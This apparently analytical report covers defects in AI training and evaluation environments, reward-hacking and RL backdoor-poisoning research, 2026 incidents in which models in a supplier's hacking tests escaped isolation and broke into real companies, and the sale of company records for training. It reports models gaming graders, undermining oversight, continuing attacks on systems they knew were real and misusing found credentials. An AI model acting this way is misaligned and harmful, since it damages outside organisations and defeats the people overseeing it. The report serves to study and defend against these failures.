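SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports. Three experts reviewed each task before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a specific function name that the task text never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the text left out. The text of one task described only one of the three bugs that its tests covered.

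OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve the 138 tasks consistently in 64 attempts, so flaws were probably more common among them than in the rest. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16 percent of the whole benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Training environments built from public code may therefore reward a model for remembering an answer.

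OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark in the table above, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests are especially bad for training because they let a model earn reward for incomplete work.

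Scale AI's own repair changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 percent. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent, because it includes 223 tasks in which Scale changed only the grading files, often to stop them from running unnecessary tests. The repaired version still has exploitable tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to cheat on 100 tasks from the repaired version and got a wrong solution past the tests on 23. One solution was supposed to rewrite queries but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

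Similar faults occur in mathematics, although its answers should be easier to check. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set.

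Careful review before release does not catch every fault. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that a model solves by typing commands, and its makers had people and models review it and try to cheat on it before publication. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still found 28 tasks that needed repair (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models looked for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks of this kind without seeing the graders' code. They found ways to pass 409 tasks, or 22 percent, without solving them.

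### Why private environments may be better or worse

Coding benchmarks often take their tests from open-source projects, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. A supplier that writes a task and its tests together can avoid many of the mismatches this causes between the two. But hundreds of users scrutinize popular benchmarks for free, while a private environment may have only one customer. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that "everyone" uses AI to copy websites, that the copies are buggy, and that many environments are useless as a result.

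Developers also select tasks by pass rate, which changes the mix of defects. They will probably discard a task with impossible tests because it never produces a reward, but they may keep one that the model can pass only by cheating, since it does produce rewards. Private training sets could therefore contain fewer impossible tasks than benchmarks do, but a larger share of exploitable ones.

Rajan's study has closer evidence, from three public collections of recorded attempts for training coding models. All the attempts had passed their tests. Rajan ran the solutions alongside the reference fixes and had a model judge whether the differences mattered.

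| Collection | Attempts checked | Wrong fixes that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

One of the wrong fixes removed a login system's check for an encrypted connection. Another recognised the random numbers in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. No person confirmed the verdicts, and the SWE-smith figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent in other model reviews. The rates are much lower than those for benchmarks because they count attempts in which a model submitted a wrong fix, while the benchmark rates count tasks where it could have. They could rise during reinforcement learning, as the model learns which exploits earn rewards.

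### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

A faulty environment at least wastes money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic's researchers trained models on coding environments with exploitable graders and gave them hints about the flaws. The models learned to cheat, and they also became more likely to pursue harmful goals and undermine human oversight in situations unrelated to the tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study and repeats its main experiment.

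The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but this no longer leads to other bad behaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model also learns to act like a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion weights, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training and scored higher on tests of misaligned behaviour. Inoculation prompting kept those scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat, and repairing the environment also worked.

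Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Such protection would help a developer that doesn't know which purchased environments are faulty. The model did speak well of reward hacking after this training, but once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Developers therefore can't yet rely on this kind of preparation to make any environment they buy safe to train on.

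Other results on inoculation are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated almost every time when a training prompt drew attention to the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that prompt. Another replication, cited by Jose and Stastny, found that inoculation did not measurably help prevent broader misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem so that it appears only in certain contexts. Repairing the grader is safer because it removes the reward for cheating.

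### Evidence for deliberate tampering

*Backdoors in RLVR* is the experiment closest to buying a tampered environment. Its attacker can add tasks to a training set but cannot change the grader. The researchers added 200 tasks, about 2 percent, to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and coding tasks, and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. When the backdoor's trigger was present, the models produced harmful answers 60 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 25 percent before training. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as models trained on clean tasks and about as good at the tasks.

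A buyer could probably have noticed this attack by reading a sample of the mathematics tasks, because the added tasks combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. An automatic check that the answers were correct would not have detected it.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that training with rule-based rewards uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to poison. This protects developers from annotators who falsify comparisons, but not from a supplier that writes the tasks and the grader.

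Research in other settings suggests what an attacker with more control could do. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines decentralised training, where several parties contribute answers to a shared run. In its attack, a malicious participant adds unwanted text to a correct answer. Because GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, it reinforces that text along with the solution. *SleeperNets* (2024) planted backdoors in conventional reinforcement learning agents by changing their rewards and observations, at poisoning rates below 0.05 percent.

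These experiments show that someone who controls a few tasks can plant a backdoor in a fairly small model. It is still conjecture that a supplier could do this to a leading developer's model, which is much larger, trains on many suppliers' environments and usually gets further safety training. Unlike the attacker in *Backdoors in RLVR*, a supplier has the advantage of also writing the grader, but it has to hand the grader over as code, which the customer can read and keep as evidence. Accidental defects are much better documented than deliberate tampering, and many of the same checks can find both.

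### Acceptance testing

Acceptance testing, which means checking a delivery before using it, can be cheap for environments. Rajan spent about $14 on model calls to test 49 tasks, far less than a single task usually costs to buy.

The simplest test is to run the supplier's reference solution, which should pass, and then submit the starting files unchanged, which should fail. All 642 tasks in Scale AI's repaired benchmark meet both conditions. But this doesn't show that the task text is complete, since whoever wrote the reference solution may know what the tests require. Scale therefore had a second engineer solve each task whose instructions it had rewritten, working from the text alone. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. A founder told Barber and Denain that a blind solve like this is also how to tell whether a task that models never pass is possible.

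Next, the buyer should submit deliberately wrong solutions, which a capable model can produce if asked to cheat. When Rajan tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 produced solutions that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference on 11 tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs. A buyer should therefore use the strongest model available and repeat the attack.

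The buyer also has to check that these supposed exploits are wrong. When Rajan showed Sonnet 5.5 none of the reference solution, 31 percent of its supposed exploits were the reference solution, and some of the others may have been valid alternatives. Running a supposed exploit and the reference solution on the same inputs shows where they differ, and a person can then decide whether the difference matters.

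Another way to produce wrong solutions is to damage the output of a correct one, for example by shuffling rows or scaling numbers. Rajan tried 780 such changes on 40 scientific tasks, and five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the main results were missing. The model's one-shot attempts to cheat had not exposed any of these five graders.

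A small trial run shows what the model learns to do to earn reward. Developers should read the attempts with the highest rewards, because successful exploits will be among them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) did this during a real training run across 147 environments. Every one to three days, it searched 10,000 to 100,000 attempts for warning signs, such as a model opening the grader's files or downloading code from outside. It also reconstructed the work from the three best attempts in each environment to see what the model actually did. Many attempts with identical scores were another warning sign, because they often meant that a fixed answer was earning partial reward.

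One trial run without cheating doesn't prove that an environment has no exploits. Some of Jose and Stastny's models never learned to cheat in an environment where others cheated almost every time. A developer should run several trials and score the model's finished work with tests that the supplier has never seen. If the reward rises and those scores do not, the model has probably found an exploit.

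Repaired tasks need the same checks as the original ones. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and 62 percent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. A second model, which judged whether the new tests worked, was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running them. Some flaws are easier to fix for all tasks at once. Scale now grades a model's changes in a fresh copy of the environment, so a fake Python program left in the old workspace has no effect.

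Suppliers could do much of this testing before delivery, but they have an incentive to do less. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck". Another said that difficulty producing enough tasks of the required quality limited the company's revenue. A supplier in that position earns more in the short term by lowering its standards, so a buyer should run at least some of the tests itself.

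### How much a clean sample proves

Having people examine every task is often too expensive for buyers. If a share p of the tasks is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks are all sound is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A buyer that finds no defects in 60 randomly chosen tasks can be 95 percent confident only that the defect rate is below about 5 percent. In an order of 2,000 tasks, about 100 could still be defective. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the buyer would need to check 300 tasks and find no defects.

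The rule assumes that reviewers notice every defect in the tasks they examine. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with a defect rate of about 10 percent.

Sampling is even less likely to catch tampering, because an attacker may need to alter only a few tasks. If 2 percent of tasks are poisoned, as in *Backdoors in RLVR*, a random sample of 60 has a 30 percent chance of missing all of them. If someone has tampered with five tasks in 2,000, the chance of missing them all rises to 86 percent.

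Buyers should therefore run the automatic tests on every task and have people review only a sample, which should include work by each author. They should also have a reviewer read every distinct grader. An imitation of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, and if these share a grader, the reviewer only has to read that grader once.

Even if an environment passes every check, the results go out of date. Buchanan and colleagues found that in 12 of the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. A buyer can catch many of these defects by rerunning the reference solution regularly and after every update. Rerunning it won't show whether a newer model can exploit a grader that its predecessor could not, so the buyer also has to repeat the attempts to cheat with each new model.

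## Purchased environments as running software

Even after testing a grader thoroughly, a buyer may still not know what the rest of the environment does when it runs, or what a model can reach from inside it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests run by a single supplier, Irregular. The test environments had internet access, although they were supposed to be cut off from it.

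### What comes with the grader

An environment usually arrives as a container image, a file from which a developer can start thousands of identical containers. The supplier writes only part of what is in it. An imitation of Excel might run on a version of Linux maintained by volunteers and use a hundred software packages written by strangers. Any of this code can do whatever the container's permissions allow. The environment may also hold credentials, such as the key a grader uses to call a language model to apply a rubric. Network rules determine which other machines the environment can contact.

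A developer can run a purchased environment on its own servers, or leave it on the supplier's servers and let the model send commands over the internet. The model's weights stay with the developer either way.

| | On the developer's servers | On the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the model's output | The developer, unless the code leaks it | Both companies |
| Who controls the network | The developer | The supplier |
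| Who keeps the logs | The developer | The supplier, though the developer can record what its model sends and receives |
| What a hacked supplier endangers | Anything the container can reach, possibly including the weights | The model's output, and the replies it learns from |

When the supplier hosts the environment, outside code stays away from the model's weights, but the supplier can record everything an unreleased model does there, and a competitor could train on those recordings. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that the buyer also depends on infrastructure it often cannot inspect.

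A developer that hosts the environment itself should keep it on separate machines. Anthropic says its cybersecurity evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems or customer data. This separation protects the developer, but it does not protect outsiders if the environment can reach the internet.

### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular measures how well unreleased models can hack. It is based in Tel Aviv and has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* All the incidents happened in evaluation environments, which developers use to measure a model rather than train it. The usual task was to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

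Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. By publication, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.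 Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same partner built the evaluations in all four cases.

Two of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 are easy to confuse. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI's 4 August statement, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), attributes this to a misconfiguration and describes it as separate from the Hugging Face incident. In the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models got around isolation controls during OpenAI's internal evaluations, whereas Irregular's environment had no working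 isolation.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside organisation's service (letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*, press reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not confirmed this. Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full report once it had the facts (Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*).

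Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials it had found in public repositories in the other two. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three instances and Google told the companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. That argument is generous to Google, since the model stopped only after it had entered the systems.

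The number of organisations affected is unclear. Adding up the developers' figures would probably count some victims twice, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. Its engineers had checked that no real company shared the fictional company's name, but they missed a little-known domain. The models also had unintended internet access. They went outside the simulation in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the problem hard to spot.

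This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, which describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also noted that the post gave no dates or other details that an outsider could check. The open network is the better explanation, because the fictional company's name would not have mattered on a sealed network.

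Irregular was also slow to disclose the extent of the problem. Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked on 7 August whether other clients were affected, but a spokesperson would not go into details. Irregular later said that it had told all the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google when Martin asked.

### How one mistake reached four developers

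Suppose four developers each build their own test environment, and each has a 5 percent chance of leaving it open to the internet. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four do so is one in 160,000. If all four instead use the same supplier's environment without checking it, and the supplier is as likely to make the mistake as each developer was, the chance that all four environments are open is 5 percent.

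Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents were mainly a problem of supplier management rather than of four developers losing control of their models. This is mostly right, but the supplier's mistake does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued its attack when other models stopped.

The evidence suggests that the developers relied on someone else to check the isolation, though none of them has said so. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew the machines were online. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that such evaluations typically have internet access. If so, one company may have considered an open connection normal while the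 other was telling its model that there was none. A developer may also feel reassured because its competitors use the same supplier, though those competitors may be reassured for the same reason.

Sharing a supplier helped the warning spread. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found its first three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

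### What carries over to training

Purchased training environments create the same dependence on a supplier. Developers often buy them without exclusive rights, so one bad container image can end up at several companies. Training also involves so many attempts that rare events become likely. At a rate of six in 141,006 runs, a million training attempts would produce about 43 such incidents. The rate for spreadsheet tasks would presumably be much lower, because nobody has told the model to attack anything.

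Impossible tasks are a problem in both evaluation and training. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its fictional target and looked for another. A broken coding task could similarly lead a model to look outside its environment, and the grader would reward it if it found the answer there. The harm in an evaluation falls on the outside company, but a model in training may also learn to repeat the behavior.

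Monitoring for intrusions should in one respect be easier during training than during hacking tests. Irregular says that ordinary security tools flag much of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, so an attack on a real company is hard to pick out. The same attack would stand out in an environment meant for editing invoices. But if a monitor affects the reward, training may teach the model to evade the monitor.

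Internet access is also harder to justify in training than in hacking tests. Irregular argues that a hacking test sometimes needs the internet to be realistic, since real attackers use it, but a model can learn to fix a discount code or build a pivot table without it.

### Keeping an environment sealed

The safest default is to block every connection and then allow the few that a task needs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that when partners test its models with reduced safeguards, their environments should by default connect only to the model's programming interface, with the access keys kept outside. For other connections, US government guidance recommends a short list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An instruction in the prompt does not replace these controls.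 Anthropic now tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model told that it has no access may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

Someone who did not configure the block should test it. The tester can start the environment, try to contact an outside machine they control, by name and by numerical address, and confirm that nothing arrives. The test takes minutes, and one attempt would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's environment. Anthropic wants this checked before every evaluation because settings change. A simple connection test will miss subtler flaws, so Anthropic also asks partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

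Software packages need to be both pinned and scanned. Pinning records the exact version and digital fingerprint of each package, so that every copy of the environment installs identical files. Scanning compares those files with lists of known flaws and malicious code. If the pinned version is already poisoned, every copy will install the poisoned files. Scanning misses anything nobody has reported yet, as may happen in the first hours after an attack like the one on LiteLLM, the software involved in Mercor's breach. Waiting a few days before accepting new releases helps. Mythos 5's package was online for only about an hour, so a developer who waited would not have installed it.

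The scanner also needs isolation. The security company in Anthropic's second incident was hit because its scanner examined the package by installing it on a machine where the model's code could take credentials. Many developers keep an internal store of approved packages so that environments don't need the internet, but a model can attack the store too. In the Hugging Face incident, according to SC Media, OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw in this kind of software.

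An environment should contain no credentials that work anywhere else. A simulated bank can accept a made-up password. If a grader has to call a real language model, a separate service can hold the key and forward the request. Then a model that searches the container finds no credentials it can use elsewhere.

The developer should keep its own logs even when the supplier hosts the environment. SC Media recommends a "receipt" for every evaluation, recording the version, the configuration and who approved it, so that a customer can check months later whether a newly discovered fault affected its runs. Logs are of little use if the developer reviews only a sample. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six bad ones.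 Network logs are quicker to search, because any successful outside connection from a sealed environment is a fault, whatever the model was doing.

One named party should be responsible for isolation and have the authority to stop a run. This will usually be whoever hosts the environment, since only the host can change the network settings. The other company should still test the isolation itself, because a contract can settle who pays for a failure but can't detect an open connection.

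### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under the new partner rules. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape an environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched its recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of several misconfigured environments, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

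Anthropic also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks and gave them a version of the classifier designed not to reward evasion. Most were running again by 31 August, but some still awaited manual review. Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults including exploitable graders and misconfiguration. Errors in the surrounding software had also caused some runs to train on the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide that reasoning. Anthropic does not say how many of these environments came from outside suppliers.

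OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, credentials and monitoring with outside testers, but its August statement announced no finished rules. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Irregular says it is adding safeguards, reviewing more runs by hand and rechecking fictional names before each evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with Irregular, so they still share a supplier.

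On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that covers both training and evaluation of "super intelligence", their term for the most advanced AI. It advises organisations to test controls before use and to confirm that monitoring and network blocks work before restarting a model after an incident, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. The guidance is mainly about models that misbehave without anyone telling them to. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", so it would not cover a model following hostile instructions that a supplier hid in an environment, although the same network blocks would limit the damage.

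## Licensed and second-hand datasets

Developers have difficulty finding out where a finished dataset came from and what happened to it before delivery. This has become harder as they buy more second-hand records, such as emails, chats and files that people wrote for their jobs without expecting a model to train on them. A finished dataset does not run like an environment, so it cannot give a model a way onto the internet.

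### From the original owner to the developer

The original owner often sells through a broker, which collects the records, removes personal details and licenses the result to developers. One broker, Mercor, describes its process in *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*. The owner chooses which systems to include and gives Mercor read-only access. Mercor's software then copies the contents once and masks identifying details. The buyer typically receives the dataset two to four weeks after the owner signs.

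| Step | What the buyer cannot see |
|---|---|
| The owner selects records | What the owner left out, and what it had promised customers or staff about secrecy |
| A broker acquires them | Whether they came from the owner or from another broker, and who else has a copy |
| A cleaner removes personal details | What the records looked like before, and so what the cleaner missed or damaged |
| The broker delivers the files | Whether someone changed them on the broker's servers |
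| The broker sends updates | Whether the new records come from the same systems and went through the same cleaning |

Mercor promises owners that no buyer sees the raw data. That protects the people who wrote the messages, but it also prevents buyers from comparing the cleaned records with the originals.

Suppose a broker offers 200,000 customer support tickets from a bankrupt software company. The founder selling them may have no right to do so if a lender now owns the company's assets. The tickets may contain customers' passwords. A chatbot may have written a third of them, although the broker describes them all as human work. Someone may also have added a few hundred tickets in which the recommended fix for a login problem is to turn off a security check. A buyer needs different evidence for each problem. For example, a court order can establish who owns the tickets, but not whether anyone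 has altered them.

### The trade in company records

Developers want these records because they show how people do a job from start to finish. 凤凰网's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The complaint is in an IT ticket, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and GitHub records the change to the code. A model can learn to do IT support from these records together.

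The same article reports that Warmly, a startup, announced in late June 2026 that HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's internal data, including code, Slack messages, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, refused this and several similar approaches. Protege, which helps companies work out whether they can sell their data, had handled at least $100 million in deals by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

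Failed companies usually get less than Mercor offered Warmly. According to Jacobs in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has arranged nearly 100 such sales in a year for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total that founders received at over $1 million, which suggests that most payments were near the bottom of that range. Larger businesses can earn more. Ali Ansari of Micro1 says that about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale, and that payouts range from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a few million (Small, 2026, *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack*). In October, Micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion on company data over the next 12 months (*Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*).

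Employees generally cannot stop these sales. Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack* explains that Slack's terms treat the employer as the customer and give it all the workspace's data, including messages. Many employees also sign over the rights to their work when they are hired. But these terms only settle ownership between the employer and its staff. A Slack channel may also contain data the employer has no right to sell, such as a client's unpublished accounts that it promised to keep secret.

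Some sellers may not own the records they offer. Nick Heiner, who works on training environments at Surge AI, was offered a large company's codebase for millions of dollars and concluded that the group had no right to sell it. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* relays his account from Business Insider and also reports that some companies get only 48 hours to accept an offer for their records, which leaves little time to review their customer contracts.

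### Spirit Airlines

The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records is the best documented, because it went through a bankruptcy court. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026, and Google won an auction for the records in August with a bid of $10 million. The court named Mercor, which had bid $7.5 million, as the backup buyer. Court records cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million* listed 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chats. The sale excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles.

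Google said it would "not receive any personal information" from the internal Spirit Airlines data it was buying, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Why is Google buying defunct Spirit Airlines’ internal data?*. That depended on an anonymisation firm that Google would choose and pay, according to the sale agreement, as reported in The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The firm also had to preserve "referential integrity", so that related emails, IT tickets and code changes would stay linked after it removed names.

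The flight attendants' union objected that someone could use those links to identify individuals or small groups (CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*). According to Fortune (2026), the union also complained that the auction filing did not address whether the records were confidential. Confidentiality is a separate problem from identification, since a message without names can still reveal a company's negotiating plans.

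In November, Google agreed to stricter terms that exclude medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files and identity documents, and that bar it from trying to identify anyone. Tonic AI will clean the data, and an independent assessor, chosen with the union, will review the result. The union then withdrew its objection. On 17 November, Judge Sean Lane approved the sale and found that the cleaning procedures complied with data protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

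One term may still discourage thorough cleaning. Google can withdraw if the cleaning removes more than 8 percent of the data, according to Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026), so Spirit's creditors could lose $10 million if the cleaning is too strict. The size of the archive is also unclear. Infobae cites a later summary of the court file that counts 1.9 billion emails in 91,000 accounts, 19 times the August figure. The larger number may include a copy of each email for every recipient, but neither source explains the difference.

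Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company that benefits from such worries, told Smalley that Google's promise does not remove the danger, because someone "always finds an opening" when such a dataset is copied or breached. "Always" is too strong, but Google's promise does not bind people who steal the data. The union could at least object at a public hearing, while employees whose messages a broker sells privately may never hear about the sale.

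### Why removing names may not hide people

Mercor says its software irreversibly masks more than 60 types of sensitive identifier and that the finished dataset contains no personal data. The number of types doesn't measure how many names the software misses. If an archive contains 100 million names and the software catches 99.9 percent of them, 100,000 remain. Ansari admits that Micro1's anonymisation isn't foolproof. Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, warned in Futurism's article that badly anonymised data could expose people to the buyer and leak into a model's answers.

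Even perfect masking of names leaves other clues. In this invented example, a company with 400 employees sells its chats. The software has replaced one woman's name with "Person 17" throughout, but anyone who reads the messages can still learn a good deal about her:

| What the messages reveal about Person 17 | Employees who fit everything so far |
|---|---|
| Works at the company | 400 |
| Is an accountant | 12 |
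| Started in spring 2021 | 3 |
| Worked on opening the Lisbon office | 1 |

Person 17's public LinkedIn profile lists the same job, start date and project as the masked messages, so a stranger can name her without reversing the masking. Her manager mentions in another message that she will miss Tuesdays because of chemotherapy, so the stranger learns that too. European law also counts information as personal if someone could reasonably identify the person indirectly, so Mercor's claim that such data falls outside most privacy rules depends on how well the cleaning handles clues like these.

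Suppose a dataset of workplace conversations includes an accountant in Lisbon who mentions her chemotherapy. Whoever cleans the data could give her a different label in each conversation, blur the dates and delete the project's name. A stranger reading the dataset would then have much more trouble connecting the chemotherapy to her. But the data would no longer show one employee's work from the first request to the finished accounts, which is what the developer is paying for.

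### Contractors' work from earlier jobs

Developers can also get a company's documents from its current or former workers. In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and the supplier Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from current or earlier jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says they wanted the documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images and code themselves rather than descriptions, each paired with the original request, such as one from a manager. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time, and provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help contractors remove private or proprietary details.

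Outlook Business describes the material as meant for training and evaluation, while *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) presents the project as a way to test models. A document used only for testing does not change the model's weights, but the developer and its supplier still have a copy.

Contractors who use the scrubbing tool have to make a difficult legal judgement about what to remove. Someone who wrote a sales forecast three years ago may not remember what their contract said about confidentiality, and nobody from the former employer is there to object. The contractor also has a reason to remove as little as possible, because a forecast without its figures is a poor example of real work.

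According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company tells contractors not to upload documents from a former workplace, but acknowledged that "there are things that happen" at Mercor's scale. He argues that knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. This is reasonable for general skill, but many employers would object if the knowledge included their prices. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Mercor was paying people for materials from previous work, such as "4D physics scenes with camera data". Mishra (2026), in *Mercor offers to buy people's past work materials to train AI*, notes that confidentiality agreements and intellectual property law probably protect many of these materials. Some freelancers own what they made, so not every purchase would break Foody's rule.

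A secret in a document can enter a model in two ways. The model may train on the document and memorise parts of it. Clubic cites a 2020 study by teams from OpenAI and Google, which showed that language models can memorise passages word for word and that the right prompts can extract them. Alternatively, a supplier may turn the document into a task. For example, a consultant might upload a medical company's pricing spreadsheet, and the supplier might write a rubric that awards points for giving hospitals a 14 percent discount. A model trained with that rubric would learn to recommend the discount without seeing the spreadsheet. A tool that removes names would not help, because it would leave the secret discount in the rubric.

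### Strangers' social media profiles

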